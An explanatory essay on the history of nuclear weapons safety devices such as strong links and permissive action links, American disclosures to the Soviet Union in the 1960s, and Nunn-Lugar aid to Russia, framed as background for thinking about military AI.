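# Helping a rival avoid nuclear accidents without limiting its arsenal: the Soviet, Russian and Pakistani cases, and military AI

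## How does making a rival's weapons safer differ from limiting them?

Nuclear safety assistance is help that one state gives another to prevent the accidental detonation, theft or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It can be ideas, equipment, training or money. Since the 1960s the United States has considered offering it to other nuclear powers, including rivals. American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks on US weapons, and after 1991 the United States paid to secure warheads in Russia. It reportedly spent about $100 million on nuclear security in Pakistan, but it kept its advanced locks from Pakistan and turned down a request from China. The terms varied, as did the extent to which the help came without limits on the recipient's arsenal. Scholars have since asked whether a similar approach could reduce the dangers of military artificial intelligence.

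The need for such help starts with what governments require of their own weapons. Sandia National Laboratories, the engineering arm of the US weapons programme, says American warheads must always work if the president authorises their use and never work otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter.

A nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise, and these requirements conflict because a switch that keeps a bomb from arming by mistake is one more part that can break when the bomb has to work. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver recounts that when his predecessors asked for an extra safety switch on ballistic missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army resisted, arguing that it would hurt reliability. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, he writes,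 improvements that designers thought urgent routinely waited years for military approval and money from Congress. Sandia developed a much better safety system in 1972, but only 52 per cent of American weapons had it in 1990, as Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) reported in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* after a review for Congress.

One accident shows what those delays risked. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. One broke up on impact, and the other came down under its parachute with little damage. The breakup of the plane and the fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, credited "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" in the safe position with preventing a nuclear explosion.

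The Goldsboro accident happened in the United States, but American bombers carrying nuclear weapons have also crashed abroad. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosive in two of its bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 burned on the ice off Thule, in Greenland, with four bombs aboard, and the clean-up removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

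Failures in a country's nuclear safety could expose its rival to attack as well as contamination. If a warhead exploded by accident during a crisis, its owner might mistake the blast for the start of an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. A missile fired by a rogue crew would probably land on the rival too. Weaver supports sharing safety methods with adversaries because an accidental detonation "would affect everybody". A government can regard another state's arsenal as a mortal threat and still want to prevent anyone from setting it off by mistake.

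### Safety, security and arms limits

Nuclear weapons safety covers the measures that prevent an accidental detonation, such as one caused by a fire or a crash. A simple example is the choice of chemical explosive in a warhead. According to Drell and colleagues, conventional explosive can be set off by an impact at roughly 100 miles an hour, while "insensitive" explosive needs 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour.

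Nuclear weapons security covers the measures that prevent theft or unauthorised use, such as guards, fences and coded locks. American officials often divide this further. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full version of the same review, uses "security" for preventing unauthorised physical access and "control" for preventing unauthorised use. It also warns that measures taken for safety, security or control affect the other two. The boundaries are a matter of convention, and the Department of Defense counts preventing unauthorised actions as part of weapon system safety.

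Arms limits are agreed restrictions on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. The standard example is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which capped the long-range warheads that Washington and Moscow could deploy.

Arms limits create a stronger incentive to cheat than safety measures do. A limit reduces what a state can do on purpose, so a government that has promised to hold fewer warheads may gain by hiding some, and the other side wants inspectors and a way to count. A government that has put a safer explosive into its warheads has much less to gain by secretly taking it out again. Safety measures reduce what can happen against a state's wishes, so the state has its own reasons to keep them. A country can therefore, in principle, help a rival with safety without a treaty.

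The distinction is less clear in practice, because making a weapon safer can reduce its military performance. Insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy by weight as the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the United States chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. According to Drell and colleagues, the safer explosive would have meant a modestly lower yield, a range perhaps 10 per cent shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain close to insignificant for weapons kept isolated on submarines. The three reviewers were less comfortable with the choice, and noted that arms control might ease the trade-off. If later rounds of START cut the number of warheads on each missile, a Trident with every available safety feature could fly farther than the existing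 one.

Some measures both make weapons safer and limit them, and the most important is keeping a weapon's parts separate. Early American bombs had removable cores of nuclear material, which crews kept apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. The United States had five nuclear weapon accidents in 1950 and more than thirty further accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960. Weaver judges that these early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear detonation because the cores were not in the weapons. In the late 1950s designers moved to the "sealed pit", with the nuclear material built in at the factory. Sealed weapons were easier for crews to handle and quicker to use, but the nuclear material could no longer be kept apart, so preventing an accidental nuclear detonation depended on switches instead.

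Storing warheads apart from their missiles protects against accidents and rogue crews without reducing the number of warheads, but it means the owner can't use the weapons as quickly. That delay matters a great deal to a rival, because an arsenal stored this way cannot strike within minutes. Separating warheads is a safety measure when a government does it for its own peace of mind, but the same physical step is a restriction on deployment, and therefore an arms limit, when two governments agree to it and check on each other. The United States has reduced its readiness unilaterally for safety. It ended its round-the-clock flights of armed bombers the day after the Thule crash, and in June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took a short-range missile off bombers on alert because of worries about what a fire might do to its warhead.

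Deployment can greatly affect the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Weaver reports that an early military study put the chance at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. With the weapons loaded on aircraft, the study estimated a one in five chance each decade that a hydrogen bomb would explode accidentally, and a certainty that an atomic bomb would. These estimates were rough, and events did not bear them out, but the difference between the storage and aircraft figures comes almost entirely from where the weapons were.

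This overlap also creates a risk for the state that offers help. In the mid-1990s a Sandia study and a NATO research workshop examined whether the five recognised nuclear powers should exchange safety methods. Both favoured informal exchanges, but they listed drawbacks, including that safer designs might make an adversary's weapons more ready or reliable. A state that keeps its warheads in pieces because it does not trust them assembled could assemble them once it had better switches, as the United States did in the 1950s. A state with good locks may feel free to spread its weapons more widely. Safety assistance can therefore change how a rival deploys its weapons, even though it does not limit their number.

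### How the devices work

The two-person rule, the oldest safeguard, needs no hardware. It requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. The Department of Defense screens them with a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a records check and an interview, and re-evaluates them periodically. The rule protects against one disloyal or unstable person, but not against an aircraft fire.

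Strong and weak links are designed to keep a warhead from detonating in a burning aircraft by controlling electricity, which its firing system needs to work. Designers therefore enclose the critical parts in an exclusion region, where a barrier keeps out lightning, power surges and stray current. The strong link is the gateway that lets the legitimate signal through the barrier.

A strong link is a rugged switch that stays in its safe position until it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses, the "unique signal". Engineers choose a pattern that a storm, a fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Any other pattern locks the switch in the safe position. Engineers at Sandia designed the first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). Workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

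Modern American designs use two strong links, and the weapon cannot arm unless both operate. One requires human intent, because a person has to enter a pattern that the weapon does not store. The other receives its pattern only when sensors have registered the right flight trajectory.

Those sensors descend from the environmental sensing device (ESD), a component that blocks arming until the weapon has gone through the conditions of its intended flight. A ballistic missile warhead leaves and re-enters the atmosphere in a predictable sequence, which instruments such as accelerometers can check. An ESD therefore keeps a warhead from arming on a truck or in storage. However, it can detect motion and pressure but not whether a crew intended to release the weapon. Weaver asks how an ESD could tell whether a bomb was dropped deliberately or fell out of a disintegrating aircraft. This problem arose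 in practice at Goldsboro, and the intent link is the solution to it.

No barrier can survive every accident, and a long fuel fire may eventually destroy any switch. So designers add a weak link, a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails under less heat or force than the strong links can withstand. Drell and colleagues give capacitors as an example. As a fire grows, the weak link fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time its barrier fails.

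### Two strong links and one chance in a million

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set numerical safety standards that the United States still uses, essentially unchanged. Before anyone sends the arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

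Testing alone cannot establish odds like these. An engineer would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails less than once in a million times. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand times would take about three thousand trials without a failure. That is a lot of testing but conceivable, so designers build a very safe system out of moderately safe parts.

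Drell and colleagues report that analyses and tests support a failure rate better than one in a thousand for a single strong link, over a very broad range of accident conditions. Let $A$ be the failure of the first link in an accident and $B$ the failure of the second. The chance that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that the second link fails given that the first already has. If the links are independent, the failure of the first makes no difference to the second, and $P(B \mid A)$ is simply $P(B)$. The result is then less than $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, or one in a million. A third independent safeguard of the same quality would bring it below one in a billion.

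The pair's safety depends on the links failing independently. Suppose each link fails once in a thousand accidents, but the kind of accident that defeats the first also defeats the second one time in ten. The chance of a double failure is then $10^{-3} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-4}$, a hundred times what the standard allows. Even if the first link were ten times more reliable, the chance would still be ten times the limit. Past a certain point, a designer gains more from making the links different than from making either one stronger.

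At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft and the fall that followed damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly understated the risk. The modern arrangement is meant to avoid this problem. One strong link responds to human input and the other to the weapon's flight, and each requires a different signal pattern. The weak link guards against the worst shared cause of failure, since a fire hot enough to threaten both strong links should make the weak link fail first and disable the weapon.

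Even so, the one-in-a-million figure rests on engineering argument, and nobody has measured it. Drell and colleagues wrote that it is physically impossible to confirm such figures for all contingencies. Weaver adds that independence gets harder to achieve as a system grows more complex. The caution dates back to the late 1960s, when Sandia's safety engineers began burning and crushing components and found that parts designers had trusted to isolate the weapon behaved unpredictably. They showed the charred circuit boards to managers and Pentagon visitors, and a new design philosophy followed within two years.

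### Coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) guards against a person who has the weapon but no authority to use it. The Department of Defense defines it as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. That code has to stay secret, because an unauthorized person could use it. The pattern that operates a strong link need not be secret, because a strong link guards against accidents such as lightning strikes. This difference matters for any exchange between rivals.

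The United States first used the locks on its own weapons abroad. Around 1960, inspectors at bases in Europe found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with US bombs, with one American sentry as the only sign of US control. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The locks grew more elaborate over the following decades. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's web page *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists lock categories A to F, omitting E. Category A locks were electromechanical switches with four-digit codes, and the United States had retired or replaced most of them by 1987. Crews could operate Category B locks from the ground or from the aircraft, and later versions allowed a limited number of tries before shutting until someone reset them. Category C had a six-digit code. Category D accepted several six-digit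 codes, and Category F several twelve-digit codes.

A code of $n$ digits has $10^n$ combinations, which is ten thousand for four digits and a trillion for twelve. If the code is random and the lock allows $k$ different guesses, the chance that one of them is right is $k/10^n$. The table uses $k = 10$ as an illustration.

| PAL category | Code length | Possible codes | Limit on tries | Chance that ten guesses include a given code |
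|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | 10,000 | none listed | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | 4 digits | 10,000 | later versions | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 6 digits | 1 million | yes | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | 1 million | yes | 1 in 100,000 |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | 1 trillion | yes | 1 in 100 billion |

The limit on tries matters as much as the length of the code. It fixes the chance of a lucky guess in advance, however much time the intruder has, whereas without it $k$ can grow to $10^n$ and a patient intruder is sure to succeed. The limit also weakens the "always" side, since an authorised crew that enters the wrong code too often locks itself out.

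The calculation assumes that the code is random and secret, which depends on people rather than on the lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that codes might not arrive when needed. The Air Force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Both statements can be true, as no one has ever launched a Minuteman in war. If Blair is right, the lock had a hundred million possible combinations but gave effectively no protection.

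### What an owner can explain without opening the weapon

The early locks could be add-ons. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) described permissive action links (PALs) as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons. That description fits the Category A switch, which blocks arming until someone enters a code kept by a higher authority. This principle is quick to explain, and an engineer who hears it can build a version for their own country's warhead from local parts. The explanation reveals almost nothing about the American warhead, and the Americans learn nothing about the other country's.

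Designers moved away from add-on locks because a lock protects a weapon only as well as it is attached. They placed later PALs deep inside the weapon and connected Category F PALs to protective systems that make the weapon useless if someone tampers with it. The Department of Defense describes one such measure, the active protection system, in general terms. It senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. Only some American weapons have it. The weapons laboratories try to install use-control features as early as practical in a weapon's assembly and remove them as late as practical in its dismantlement, so the lock is hardly separate from the weapon.

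To explain such a lock in useful detail, an engineer would have to discuss the warhead itself, including which components are critical, where they sit and what would make them useless. Explaining some safety devices would also require details of the weapon, because a weak link has to be a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, and an ESD checks for the flight profile of a particular bomb or missile.

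The principles are still public. The Department of Defense explains the logic of strong and weak links in an open handbook. But nobody can tell a foreign engineer whether a particular weak link will fail soon enough in a particular fire without knowing the warhead's layout and materials. The warhead would be the recipient's own, so the recipient has as much reason to withhold information as the donor does.

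## What did the United States tell the Soviet Union about its weapon locks?

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States told the Soviet Union that it was putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons and explained why. American officials hoped that Soviet leaders would do the same. The Americans shared the concept and, reportedly, a film about the two-person rule, but not the locks or their designs. The two governments signed nothing, and the United States asked for no limit on the Soviet arsenal in return.

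### Telling Moscow, 1961 to 1963

American newspapers reported in 1961 that the government was developing locks for its nuclear weapons. The immediate problem was the American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, and Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for them the following June. The news also mattered to the Soviet Union, which feared that West Germany would get control of nuclear weapons. If the Americans kept the code, a German pilot could not use the bomb under his aircraft without their consent.

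The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. Moscow had sent missiles and warheads to Cuba, some 6,000 miles away, and Washington could not rule out that an officer there could fire one on his own.

The worry was reasonable, judging by what historians have since learned about Soviet practice. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a system that relied on custody. A separate directorate of the defence ministry kept most warheads in its own storage sites and released them only on orders from the high command, but navy crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were aboard a ship. None of the weapons had a blocking device like a PAL, so procedure and discipline would have been the main obstacles if a ship's officers had decided to fire a nuclear torpedo without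 permission.

The United States had a similar problem. Some American weapons had PALs by the time of the crisis, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. The Turks controlled the missiles and the Americans controlled the warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

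In December 1962, two months after the crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the American locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This had advantages over a diplomatic message. Moscow did not have to reply or admit that its own weapons lacked locks, Washington had nothing to negotiate, and critics at home could read exactly what the government had disclosed.

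McNaughton also briefed American academics, who could talk to Soviet colleagues more freely than officials could. They could do so at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. The eleventh conference met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in September 1963. Its proceedings (Pugwash, 1963) list three American and three Soviet members on the committee that ran the series, so an idea raised there could easily reach Moscow. Academics from the two countries could also talk at a meeting in Chicago the same year.

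An official could explain the concept without describing a warhead, and the film was about a procedure. Neither the explanation nor the film would have helped a Soviet engineer build a more powerful or more accurate weapon.

Giving the Soviets a lock would have been much harder than sharing the idea, even if Washington had wanted to do it. A Soviet general could hardly have trusted an American device inside a Soviet warhead, since it might have contained a way for the Americans to disable the weapon. Sharing the idea avoided this risk because Soviet engineers would build the device themselves. The Americans were also still working out how to design a good lock. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, one of the US weapons laboratories, began designing a system that would make a weapon unusable if someone tampered with its lock, and they first showed that the approach worked in 1964.

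### The argument in Washington

Officials disagreed about whether to tell the Soviet Union anything. Supporters thought Moscow's control over its own weapons made Americans safer, since a rogue Soviet crew would probably fire at the United States or one of its allies. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also just ended the Cuban crisis with a bargain, and such agreements do little good if a leader cannot make his own forces keep them.

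The supporters' case depended on Soviet leaders being more cautious than their subordinates. Khrushchev's decision to withdraw his missiles from Cuba gave American officials some reason to think so. The leaders' caution mattered because a lock moves power from the people holding a weapon to the leaders holding the code, and it does not stop an attack that those leaders order.

Some opponents feared a backlash at home, because the government would be explaining part of its nuclear weapons programme to the country that had just put missiles in Cuba. Congress was already watching arms control closely. The U.S. Senate's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), the record of a hearing held a month before the crisis, lists Secretary of State Dean Rusk among the witnesses and McNaughton as accompanying another Pentagon official. Sharing the information through a speech and some conversations among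 academics limited the political risk, because critics could not point to any American hardware in Soviet hands.

Opponents also worried that a Soviet government with good locks would be more willing to put its forces on full alert. Soviet readiness was low, which benefited the United States. Podvig finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, and the early ballistic missiles were kept without their warheads. American experience gave the worry some support. The US military resisted PALs for years, then accepted them partly because locks would let it disperse weapons in a crisis and still keep control of them.

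Soviet missiles became much readier in the second half of the 1960s, when crews began to take charge of silo missiles with the warheads already installed. Podvig links this change to a new generation of missiles that could stay ready for longer, so the American disclosures probably had little to do with it.

*Newsweek* reported the episode in 1969. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the Kennedy administration on the danger of accidental war, remarked on how simple the idea was. Because it was so simple, a speech and a few conversations could be enough to convey it. Soviet engineers could also easily have thought of a coded lock on their own, so the effect of the disclosures is difficult to establish.

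### Did Moscow adopt locks because of this?

The Soviet Union eventually fitted its weapons with devices similar to PALs. Western analysts found one sign of this in an article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces in the 1970s and early 1980s. His article alone is weak evidence, because a commander has an obvious motive to reassure readers about his own missiles. But later Western estimates also credited Soviet weapons with such locks, and Podvig writes in his history that blocking devices arrived "much later" than the first Soviet weapons.

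None of this shows where the idea came from. Before crediting the American disclosures, a historian would want a Soviet document or a participant's memoir that connects the locks to McNaughton's speech or to the scientists' meetings. *Newsweek* and Schelling both gave the American side, which is good evidence of what Washington thought it had passed on, but not of what Soviet officials did with it.

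Soviet engineers might have developed locks anyway, for several reasons. One is that the Soviet Union already used codes to check orders. According to Podvig, an order to release nuclear weapons in the early years included an authorisation code, which the unit compared with one that the General Staff had distributed in advance. That code only proved to a person that the order was genuine, and a determined officer could ignore it. A PAL makes the same comparison inside the weapon, which was a small change from the existing practice.

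Soviet planners also needed technical controls more after the American disclosures than before them. While a separate directorate held the warheads, missile crews had none to fire. In the later 1960s the warheads moved into silos and the directorate handed the armed missiles over to their crews, so distance between crews and warheads no longer protected against a rogue launch. This change could have led the Soviet military to look for a lock even if no American had described one.

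The wider redesign of Soviet nuclear command had domestic origins. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus fought over strategy in what participants called the "small civil war". A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the Soviet Union plan to survive an attack and then retaliate. That plan required a command system that could still work under attack. According to an interview that Podvig conducted in 2002, the system's designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The Pentagon's 1968 limits covered accidental detonation instead, but both countries had started to set extremely demanding numerical targets.

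The system that came out of this work had a lock in the command network rather than in each warhead. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the top political and military leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that could carry the order. A missile crew acting alone would therefore have faced a technical barrier as well as a rule. This serves much the same purpose as a PAL, but it protects against an unauthorised missile launch better than against the theft of a single bomb.

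Because Moscow controlled its missiles centrally, an attack that killed the leadership could leave the surviving missiles unable to fire. Soviet designers responded with reserve command posts and with Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could transmit launch orders directly to the silos. Officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which a reserve post would launch automatically once certain conditions were met, but Podvig reports that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way. The American message of the early 1960s about the value of locks did not help with this problem, which may be another reason the Soviet solution looked different.

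Soviet priorities also differed from American ones. The United States fitted its first PALs to short-range weapons in Europe, where allied troops or terrorists might seize them. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert with 30 years' experience in nuclear systems, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his country's 15,000 tactical weapons still had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than its strategic ones. He thought this made them more dangerous, however strict the other safeguards. If Moscow had been copying American practice closely, its tactical weapons should have been among the first to get good locks.

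These points do not rule out that the disclosures had some influence. Soviet scientists may have carried the idea home in 1963 and helped people who already wanted better controls. Knowing that the American military was accepting locks could also have made it easier to argue for them to Soviet officers who feared that a lock would jam. Moscow heard the idea and later adopted locks. The disclosures may have sped that up, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

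The American disclosures went in one direction, and at the time the United States had no inspections or Soviet replies from which to judge whether they had worked. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its command system to the United States, and might not have been believed if it had. Its 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism in the West.

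### From sharing an idea to sharing a technology

Later writing often makes the episode sound more ambitious than the record supports. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of the transfer of nuclear safety and security technologies, compares it with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan. The term "transfer" suits Ding's question, because a state that learns a principle and builds its own device has acquired a technology in a meaningful sense. His argument also depends on the difference between a simple idea and a complicated device.

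The distinction is harder to see in summaries of Ding's work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear history, describes his cases as "US nuclear safety cooperation", considers the conditions for "such transfers", and then mentions proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". This is a fair account of his work, and the review does report his point that complex technologies need closer cooperation. But a reader who knows nothing else about the 1960s could easily conclude that American engineers gave the Soviet Union locks, or at least worked with Soviet engineers on them.

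The U.S. government published a useful principle and encouraged its scientists to talk about it, and the Soviet Union could use the principle or ignore it. That is a real precedent and an easy one to follow. If the United States had transferred devices, the case would show that bitter rivals can exchange sensitive hardware. As it stands, the case provides no evidence about how rivals might cooperate on something that takes more than a conversation to explain.

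### The slow spread of American locks

The United States itself took about 25 years to replace the simple mechanical locks on its weapons in Europe, even though it had the idea, the engineers and a presidential order. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) pointed out that the first PALs arrived only after the American arsenal had grown to 20,000 weapons. He thought engineers generally ask how well a new technology performs before they ask how safe it is, and he gave steam engines and aeroplanes as other examples.

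When an armed conflict broke out in 1974 between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. The same situation had alarmed inspectors around 1960, and it had persisted for twelve years after Kennedy's order. Fitting PALs to all the tactical weapons took another two years.

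Many of the existing locks were very basic. The earliest were three-digit mechanical combination locks, and a later four-digit version let two people each hold half of the combination. According to *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Stein and Feaver's history of PALs, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981. The military finished replacing them in 1987.

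The delay was longer for the weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. With these, the danger came from American officers rather than foreign troops. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command in the late 1950s and early 1960s, later said he had worried that Power was unstable and had the practical ability to launch his force. Yet the military did not finish putting use controls on its bombers and long-range missiles until 1976 or 1977.

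Bruce Blair's disputed claim that the Minuteman code was all zeros would, if true, make the record even worse. In 2004 remarks quoted by IFLScience, he said that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to zeros to get around the safeguard Kennedy had ordered. He also said that a checklist told launch crews to make sure that "no digits other than zero" had been entered into the panel by mistake.

The navy resisted PALs longest. Frankel found in 1990 that the thousands of nuclear weapons aboard American ships and submarines still had none. The navy's reasons were that enemies were unlikely to capture a weapon at sea, that no foreign troops had custody of one, and that a submarine might be unable to receive a code when it needed it. It relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the participation of much of the crew. These are serious arguments, and the Soviet navy could have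 made all of them about its own submarines.

American officials could therefore describe the principle in Ann Arbor long before their own forces followed it. Soviet observers in the 1960s would have seen a rival that recommended locks, put them on some weapons in Europe and left most of its long-range forces without them. The American delays also suggest that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. US commanders understood how a PAL worked and still resisted it for fear that it would stop them from firing when ordered. Explaining the concept could do little to ease the same fear among Soviet commanders.

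### Proposals to share more

In the 1980s the political scientist Dan Caldwell and the physicist Gerald Johnson, a former Pentagon official for atomic energy, proposed that the United States share more about its locks than it had in the 1960s. The case for sharing had grown stronger in one respect, because both superpowers now kept thousands of warheads ready to use at short notice, so a failure of control on either side could do far more damage than in 1962. The Soviet Union also had a large stock of tactical weapons whose locks, as Pavlov later confirmed, lagged behind those on its missiles.

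The practical difficulties had grown too. The US military was retiring the add-on locks that were easiest to explain, and a detailed account of the newer built-in ones would have revealed something about American warheads to Soviet engineers. Older locks would have been safer to share and might have been good enough for weapons that had few locks of any kind. Washington could also have shared its experience in training crews and managing codes, which reveals much less about a warhead. In the 1980s, however, American officials had no regular way to work with the people who looked after Soviet warheads, and Soviet officials had little reason to show Americans which of their weapons were poorly protected.

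## Did American aid to Russia after 1991 come without arms limits?

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave officials in Moscow a reason to show Americans where their weapons were poorly protected. In November 1991, three months after a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, Congress created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, also called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Between 1992 and 2012 Congress appropriated more than $13 billion for CTR and related work in the former Soviet states, according to *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf 2012), a Congressional Research Service study.

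American aid to Russia after 1991 came with arms limits, though they affected some kinds of help far more than others. American law made the money conditional on Russia's commitment to its arms control agreements, and much of it paid for destroying missiles, silos and submarines that Russia was giving up under a treaty. The United States also paid to protect warheads that Russia was free to keep, which comes closest to helping a rival with security without limiting its arsenal.

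### The 1991 law

Nunn told the Senate that the Soviet Union, "still a nuclear superpower, is coming apart at the seams". Senators worried that a commander might seize warheads, that someone might sell them, or that unpaid weapons scientists might offer their skills to other governments. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8.

The *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* let the U.S. president take up to $400 million from the existing defence budget and encouraged him to seek repayment in oil or minerals. The money could help to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, help to "transport, store, disable, and safeguard weapons in connection with their destruction", and pay for safeguards against the spread of such weapons. Congress therefore tied the protection of warheads to their destruction from the start.

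Before any aid to destroy weapons could flow, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

1. investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons;
2. forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
3. not reusing nuclear material or other parts from destroyed weapons in new ones;
4. helping the United States to verify the destruction;
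5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

On a strict reading, these conditions covered only aid for destroying weapons, so a project that only guarded them might have been exempt. Congress rewrote the text in October 1992. The new version, in the U.S. Code's *Demilitarization of Former Soviet Union*, extended the conditions to all assistance the section authorised and made the certification annual. It also narrowed the investment condition to recipients with a treaty obligation to destroy weapons.

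The words "committed to" gave presidents a lot of discretion, because a government could count as committed to an agreement it was breaking if the president believed its leaders' promises to stop.

The programme started slowly. George H. W. Bush's administration thought it premature and spent less than $30 million in the first year. After three years the United States had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion available, and its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed. The two governments first had to sign an "umbrella agreement" on the legal status of American staff and contractors, which they did in June 1992. American negotiators then had to find out who in the new Russian state was responsible for what, and some Russian officials would not open a sensitive site unless they could visit its American equivalent.

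### What the money bought in Russia

The table gives the main sums that Congress appropriated, using Woolf's figures. Actual payments were lower, because projects took years to complete.

| Type of aid | What it paid for | Appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying delivery systems | Eliminating missiles, silos, mobile launchers and submarines | about $1.75 billion, 1993–2012 |
| Moving warheads | Armoured blankets, railcars, train shipments, emergency equipment | about $410 million, 1992–2011 |
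| Storing warheads | Fences, alarms and inventory systems at Defence Ministry sites | about $830 million, 1995–2010 |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | Containers and a storage building at Mayak | about $485 million, 1992–2001 |
| Energy Department security work | Upgrades at sites holding warheads or nuclear material | roughly $4 billion, 1993–2012 |

The sum for destroying delivery systems includes some money for Ukraine in 2012. The emergency equipment went to all four states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's figure excludes about $1 billion for detecting smuggled material at borders and ports.

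American contractors supplied the equipment and expertise to take missiles out of service, remove their warheads, and destroy the missiles, silos and submarines. The Pentagon credits the programme with helping to eliminate 768 land-based missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers, and to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. These totals cover Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia.

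A deactivated warhead has been taken off its missile but may still exist. Critics complained in the 1990s that the programme had not led to the verified dismantlement of a single warhead. The Clinton administration replied that this had never been the aim, and Russian officials insisted that they could dismantle their warheads without help. The limits that American money helped carry out therefore applied to missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers, which are also the easiest things for inspectors to count.

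It is less clear how much of this destruction would have happened without the aid. Russia had eliminated many of the weapons covered by the START treaty before much aid arrived. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 1995 that the material impact of the destruction projects had "generally been limited". The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have met the treaty's limits by itself, but argued that the aid made the reductions safer and faster.

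American aid probably had more influence on arms limits outside Russia. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed in 1992 to return the warheads on their territory to Russia, but each then had second thoughts and complained about the cost of destroying the missiles and bases. After Washington promised to help pay, all three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, as non-nuclear states and sent the warheads back. Little money had reached them by then, so most of the aid's influence must have come from the promise.

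American aid remained connected to arms limits after START. In 2002, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which capped deployed warheads without requiring either side to destroy any. Russia then asked for American help eliminating more missiles and launchers, and the Pentagon requested more money for the work. The United States paid to destroy weapons that the treaty would have allowed Russia to store.

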